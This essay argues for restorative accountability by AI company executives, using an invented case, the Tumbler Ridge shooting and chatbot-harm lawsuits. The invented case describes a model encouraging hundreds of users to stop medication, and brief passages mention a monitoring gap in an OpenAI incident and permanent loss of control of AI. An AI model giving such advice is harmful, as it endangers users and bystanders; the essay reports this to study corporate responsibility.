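Management's first list of people harmed has 15 names. A director asks who else might have been harmed. The company finds 212 users in its logs whom the model encouraged to stop taking a medicine, and writes to all of them. One of the 14, a delivery driver, had a seizure at the wheel and hit a cyclist who had never used the model. The director also finds the tester who first reported the 4% figure. A manager had moved the tester to another project for slowing things down.

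A facilitator whom neither side employs then talks to each of them privately, and they want different things. The mother of the user who died wants to read the safety officer's memo and ask the CEO why it wasn't enough. The driver lost their licence because of the seizure and wants their wages paid until they get it back. The cyclist wants money and no meeting, and the tester wants their old job. Dozens of the 212 users want to talk to a doctor that week about whether to restart their medicine. This last request is the most urgent, and a company that began by announcing a compensation fund might have missed it.

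The CEO meets the mother and anyone else who wants to come. The CEO has to admit that they read the memo, assumed without evidence that few users would follow the model's advice, and wanted the contract. The safety officer has to explain why they wrote only one memo and never called a director. The director has to explain why the committee had the memo for several days and didn't discuss it. None of them has to say that they broke the law.

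Suppose the CEO has a better defence because the assistant also caught dangerous drug combinations and kept a hundred people out of hospital. The CEO should say so, although the mother may find it hard to listen to. That benefit might even justify the decision, but the company would still have obligations to the people who were harmed, since they never agreed to be harmed for the benefit of others.

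The hospital bills and lost wages come to $1.2 million. Paying the bereaved family another $10 million would bring the total to $11.2 million, well under a third of the contract's value. Compensation based on the victims' losses can therefore leave the company better off than if it had waited, and an executive could work this out in February as well as in May. The company shouldn't make any payment conditional on silence. It also agrees to switch off advice about stopping medicines until the model meets the limit, and it reinstates the tester.

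The new duties are based on what went wrong. The CEO must answer any written reservation point by point before a release, the safety officer can delay the release until the committee has met, and the committee must record a vote. If these rules had applied in February, the directors would have had to vote on the 4% figure. They might still have approved the release, but they would all have known about the memo.

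Six months later, and again after two years, an outsider picks several releases and checks whether every reservation got an answer. The outsider also asks the mother, the driver and the tester whether they received what the company promised them, which is quicker than auditing the company's own account of what it gave them.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed two family members at home, then killed five pupils and an educational assistant at a school in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, before dying by suicide. The attack wounded 27 other people, according to the Government of British Columbia (2026).

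Eight months earlier, OpenAI's automated system had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that staff had reviewed and banned the account. They had not told the police because they did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI then required. The shooter opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the attack.

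This resembled a decision to release a model, because people inside a company weighed a danger to strangers against other considerations, and the strangers didn't know anyone was deciding.

It is still unclear who made the decision. The victims' lawyers allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the shooter a credible threat and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but executives overruled them. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports the lawyers' claim that Chris Lehane's team, which handles public relations, overruled the investigators and that Altman ratified the decision. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved and denied that public relations played any part. Kwon also said that the investigators and the legal department, who make these decisions now, report to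 the chief strategy officer, but this doesn't establish who decided not to tell the RCMP.

In early March, on a call with the province's premier, David Eby, and the town's mayor, Altman agreed to apologise. According to CJDC-TV's *OpenAI CEO agreed to apologize to Tumbler Ridge community, says B.C. premier*, Eby said everyone on the call recognised that an apology was "nowhere near sufficient" but completely necessary. Eby also credited Altman for joining a call he could have refused, and thought OpenAI's reporting standards were better than those of similar companies.

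About seven weeks later, the local news site Tumbler RidgeLines published Altman's letter to the town in *OpenAI apologizes to Tumbler Ridge* (2026). The letter contains one specific admission: "I am deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement to the account". Many corporate apologies don't name what the company failed to do. Altman also promised to keep working with governments on prevention, and said he had waited to give the community time to grieve. But he didn't explain who had decided against calling the police or why, he didn't offer the families anything, and a letter gave nobody the chance to question him.

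Cia Edmonds, whose 12-year-old daughter Maya Gebala survived being shot in the head, rejected the letter. In Energeticcity.ca's *Tumbler Ridge, B.C., families sue Altman and OpenAI over shooting* (2026), she describes OpenAI's decision as a game of chance in which only the town could lose. Seven lawsuits followed within days of the letter. Pupils and staff who had been at the school filed thirty more in September, and the province then filed one.

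### What the town asked for and what it got

The survivors who sued in September asked for money, and their other requests include the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT and OpenAI's internal documents about the decision (CFJC Today, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*, 2026).

| What people asked for | What they had received by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| An apology | A public letter from Altman in April |
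| An account of who decided not to call the police, and why | OpenAI's statement that the account fell below its threshold; a denial that Lehane was involved |
| The shooter's conversations | OpenAI gave account information to the police but refused the province's request for the records |
| Compensation, and help to build a new school | No announced settlement; OpenAI asked the court to dismiss dozens of the claims |
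| Safer reporting practices | A lower threshold for reporting and a direct contact for Canadian police |
| A legal duty to report threats | OpenAI agreed to help governments design one |

OpenAI did best on changing its practices, and the changes are sensible. O'Leary wrote that reviewers no longer need a user to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack, and that the company would report the June 2025 account if it found it today. OpenAI also promised to get better at catching banned users who return. The letter with these new promises came about two weeks after the shooting, though O'Leary said OpenAI had started revising its reporting criteria some months before the shooting.

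OpenAI's changes were all voluntary, and no Canadian law required AI companies to report such threats (The Next Web, 2026). Eby objected that a company free not to report could choose not to again. The federal minister also said OpenAI would review old flagged cases under the new standard, which could identify other people in danger, but BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* notes that the company did not specifically confirm this. O'Leary's letter does not give any named executive a new duty.

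With a lower threshold, the company will send the police more conversations from users who were writing fiction, or were angry but harmless, and who had no say in the change. Victims and a company can agree on compensation between themselves, but a legislature or regulator ought to have a say in a change that affects hundreds of millions of users.

The talks about money failed. Eby said that OpenAI had walked away from mediation and called on Altman to "be good to his word", according to CP24's *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). Kwon wrote that the company was acting with respect for the victims and would continue in good faith. Mediation is private, so outsiders can't tell who was at fault. In a Government of British Columbia statement in September, the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, complained of "no meaningful efforts to address the harm". Sharma was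 preparing to sue at the time, but her statement fits the public record.

OpenAI's main argument in court is that a Canadian court should hear the cases because they involve local policing, mental-health care and gun regulation, and because the witnesses are there (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). That is a reasonable legal argument, and those institutions may share the responsibility. But the families' lawyers say that British Columbia doesn't let the estates of murdered children claim damages from OpenAI, and that the largest punitive award in Canadian history was $1.5 million. Sharma replied that the decision not to report the shooter was made in the United States (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

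OpenAI's refusal to share the conversations is harder to defend. The company had some reason for caution while the police were investigating, and it has to consider other users' privacy, but it could still have let the families' representatives read the records in confidence. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* reports that the company has since lost a bid to keep them secret. If the families learn what was in the records through a judge's order, OpenAI will get little credit for it.

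No court has found that calling the police would have prevented the attack. Repair can begin without that finding, because the person who decided against calling could explain the decision whether or not it changed the outcome.

### Families of young people harmed by chatbots

Bond counted more than 30 other lawsuits filed against AI companies by September 2026 over suicides, shootings and other harm involving chatbot users. Most were about ChatGPT. The suit by Adam Raine's parents shows most clearly what such families want. Their law firm, Edelson PC (2026), describes it as the first wrongful-death suit against OpenAI. Besides damages, the Raines asked the court to order age checks, parental controls, an automatic end to conversations about methods of self-harm, and quarterly audits by an independent monitor.

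OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, about a month after the suit. This met part of one of the Raines' requests, and did so for everyone's children, but OpenAI never described it as something it owed the family. OpenAI gave them much less of an explanation. That same month, Adam's father, Matthew Raine, told a Senate hearing that Altman had spoken of releasing AI systems while the stakes were relatively low, and asked for whom they were low. The purpose of a restorative meeting would be to address that question. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI's lawyers had instead asked the family for a list of the people who attended Adam's memorial.

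Lawyers defending a claim ask for that sort of thing, and they may have been looking for ordinary witnesses. The legal department's job is to reduce what the company pays, so an executive can't leave repair to it.

Megan Garcia settled her case against Character.AI and its founders on terms that are not public. Character.AI had already stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025. That was a bigger change than OpenAI's, since it removed the product from the people most at risk. But the settlement left no public account of what the founders knew when they released the chatbots. Other parents would want that account as much as Garcia did.

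### A company with a seat at the table

Hugging Face fared better than any of these families. After the July attack, its chief executive got a meeting with OpenAI's executives, and OpenAI published a long technical report five weeks after disclosing its role. It is less clear whether Hugging Face got the computing power it had asked for.

The harm was also much smaller and less embarrassing to describe. Still, Hugging Face probably got the meeting partly because it is well known in the industry and OpenAI will need its cooperation again. The families in Tumbler Ridge had no such leverage until they sued.

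OpenAI still hasn't identified who approved restarting the tests. It also owed a proper answer to the two employees who had warned about monitoring, and it should have acknowledged that they had found a real gap. OpenAI hasn't reported doing either.

### Cheap apologies and expensive ones

An apology is easy for an executive to make, and a company can use one to make a story go away. Altman's letter didn't do that, since the lawsuits came anyway, but Edmonds had good reason to be suspicious of it. The six steps partly meet this objection because an apology isn't one of them. An executive who answers questions in person, hands over the memo and gives up some discretion over the next release backs up the apology with actions that are harder to take.

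Lawyers object to apologies because a plaintiff will quote them in court. The law varies by jurisdiction. Since 2006, British Columbia has barred courts from treating an apology as an admission of fault. California protects expressions of sympathy but not admissions, and American federal courts have no general protection for apologies outside settlement talks.

The best evidence on the legal risk of admitting a mistake comes from medicine. Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues (2010), in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program*, studied the University of Michigan's hospitals, which had begun to admit errors, explain them and offer compensation. New claims fell from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits, although claims were falling elsewhere in Michigan too. McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019), in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough*, studied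 state laws that only protect doctors' apologies from being used against them in court. These laws didn't reduce malpractice risk, and they seemed to increase it for doctors who don't perform surgery. Both results make sense if patients want an explanation and compensation, and if an apology alone mostly alerts them that they may have grounds to sue.

A hospital error usually harms one patient, though, while a claim against an AI developer could involve thousands, so a general counsel might reasonably doubt that Michigan's experience would apply. One compromise is to hold the meetings under the confidentiality rules for mediation, so that nobody can quote the CEO in court, while plaintiffs can still obtain the underlying documents through discovery. The company would then publish a summary that both sides accept. The public would learn less than from a trial but more than from a confidential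 settlement.

### Unequal power and scattered victims

OpenAI said in March that investors had valued it at $852 billion. A company of that size can wait much longer than a bereaved family. Jay Edelson, the families' lawyer, accuses it of trying to slow earlier cases, according to CFJC Today. An informal meeting could make the imbalance worse if a famous executive charms a grieving parent into accepting too little.

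In a repair process, the company can pay for the victims' lawyers and the facilitator without choosing either. Victims should not have to give up the right to sue to get an explanation. They should be able to go to court if the process passes a set deadline, and the time spent on it should not count against the time limit for suing. Even with these protections, repair works better alongside the courts than in place of them, because the threat of a lawsuit is probably what makes most companies take part.

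There may also be too many victims for executives to meet. New Zealand had this problem with surgical mesh, an implant that had left many patients in severe pain. In 2019 its health ministry used a restorative process in which more than 600 people told their stories, many in person to officials, and facilitators turned these accounts into a list of actions. An AI developer could do something similar after an attack on several hundred businesses. It would be much harder if a model had made millions of people slightly worse off without their noticing, and a regulator would then have to speak for them.

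Some people, like the cyclist in the invented case, will want nothing to do with the executive. They are entitled to refuse a meeting, or to attend one and still not forgive. The executive's obligations shouldn't depend on their answer. The executive can send a written explanation to those who don't want to meet, and the changes and later checks can go ahead regardless.

### Harm beyond repair

Nothing will repair the death of a child. An executive can offer at most the truth, money that helps with some practical needs, and a change that protects other children. Some families will find these worthless, and each family should be the judge of that.

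The objection is stronger for the disasters that safety frameworks mainly address. If a model helps someone kill 10,000 people, a CEO can't usefully sit down with the bereaved, and the company would go bankrupt long before it had compensated them. If people permanently lose control of AI, executives may have nobody to explain their decision to. Repair is therefore mostly for harm on the scale of a hospital, a school or another company. For anything larger, protection has to come almost entirely from duties to prevent the harm. Repair can support those duties a little, because an executive who has had to explain a small disaster to the people it affected may listen more carefully to the next warning.

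### Evidence from police stations and hospitals

Almost no research has tested whether it has that effect on executives. The strongest studies of restorative justice concern ordinary crime. *Restorative Justice Conferencing* (Strang, Sherman and colleagues, 2013) reviewed ten randomised trials of face-to-face meetings between offenders and their victims. On average, the meetings modestly reduced reoffending, and victims were more satisfied than those whose cases went only through the usual process. But everyone in the trials had agreed to take part, and the offenders were accused of crimes like assault and burglary, so the results may not apply to a chief executive with a legal team and a communications department.

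Workplace evidence is thinner and also comes from frontline staff. Kaur, de Boer and colleagues (2019), in *Restorative Just Culture*, studied Mersey Care, an English health trust that replaced much of its disciplinary process with restorative conversations. They estimated that the change saved about £2.5 million. Dekker was one of the researchers, and the study had no comparison group. The people in the conversations were mostly nurses and other staff, so the study doesn't show how well the method works on executives who make decisions such as setting the staffing budget.

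Braithwaite's *Restorative Justice and Responsive Regulation* (2002) describes the best-known case involving senior managers. In the early 1990s, agents for an Australian insurer, Colonial Mutual Life, had sold worthless policies to people in remote Aboriginal communities. Senior managers travelled to one of these communities, lived in the same basic conditions as their customers for several days and negotiated with them. The company then compensated about 2,000 policyholders and dismissed around 80 staff and agents, some of them senior. This is close to the six steps and suggests that executives can follow them. But it is one case, told by an advocate of the method, and most of the managers who made the trip had not sold the policies themselves.

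### Repair alongside punishment

The most common worry about restorative accountability for powerful people is that they will use it to escape punishment. A CEO could meet with the victims for an afternoon, appear moved, and keep the job and the bonus. Nurses have good reason to want less punishment than they get, but executives rarely get much.

The simplest approach is to keep repair separate from punishment. The board or a regulator decides on removal, clawback and fines by asking whether the executive neglected a duty, without waiting for the victims' approval. Taking part in repair might reduce the penalty slightly, as a guilty plea does, but would never give the executive immunity. In the invented case, the CEO would owe the mother an explanation and would also lose the bonus tied to the March release. The company would pay a fine large enough to remove what was left of its $40 million.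 If the company can't afford both the fine and the victims' claims, the victims should be paid first.

Requiring companies to claw back executives' bonuses after a safety failure would take new rules, because American stock exchanges require it only after a listed company corrects false accounts. Boards can choose to go further. Wells Fargo recovered about $69 million in pay from its former chief executive, John Stumpf, after its staff had opened millions of accounts that customers hadn't asked for. A regulator later fined him and banned him from banking, but none of these measures required him to explain anything to a customer.

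Dismissing an executive makes repair harder, because the person who can explain the decision leaves. In 2018, equipment owned by the California power company PG&E started a fire that destroyed most of the town of Paradise. In June 2020 its chief executive, Bill Johnson, pleaded guilty in court on the company's behalf to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter, one by one, while the judge read out the victims' names. Relatives then addressed the court. This was probably the closest an American chief executive has come to facing the victims of a company's decisions in this way. But Johnson had joined PG&E after the fire, so he couldn't tell the relatives why his predecessors had left the old equipment in place.

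An employment contract could hold back part of an executive's pay for several years and release it only after they have answered the victims' questions, so that even a dismissed CEO would have a reason to attend. The payment would depend on attendance and truthful answers but not on remorse, because paying for remorse would make it worthless.

Courts can also supervise a company after a harmful decision. British Columbia wants a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which summarises a report in the Guardian. Such an order could make OpenAI's voluntary changes binding and appoint an outside monitor to check them. But PG&E's record suggests that court supervision has limits. The company was already on probation for an earlier gas explosion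 when the Paradise fire began. The judge supervising it could impose conditions but couldn't choose who ran the company, and when the five-year probation ended, he called PG&E a "continuing menace to California".
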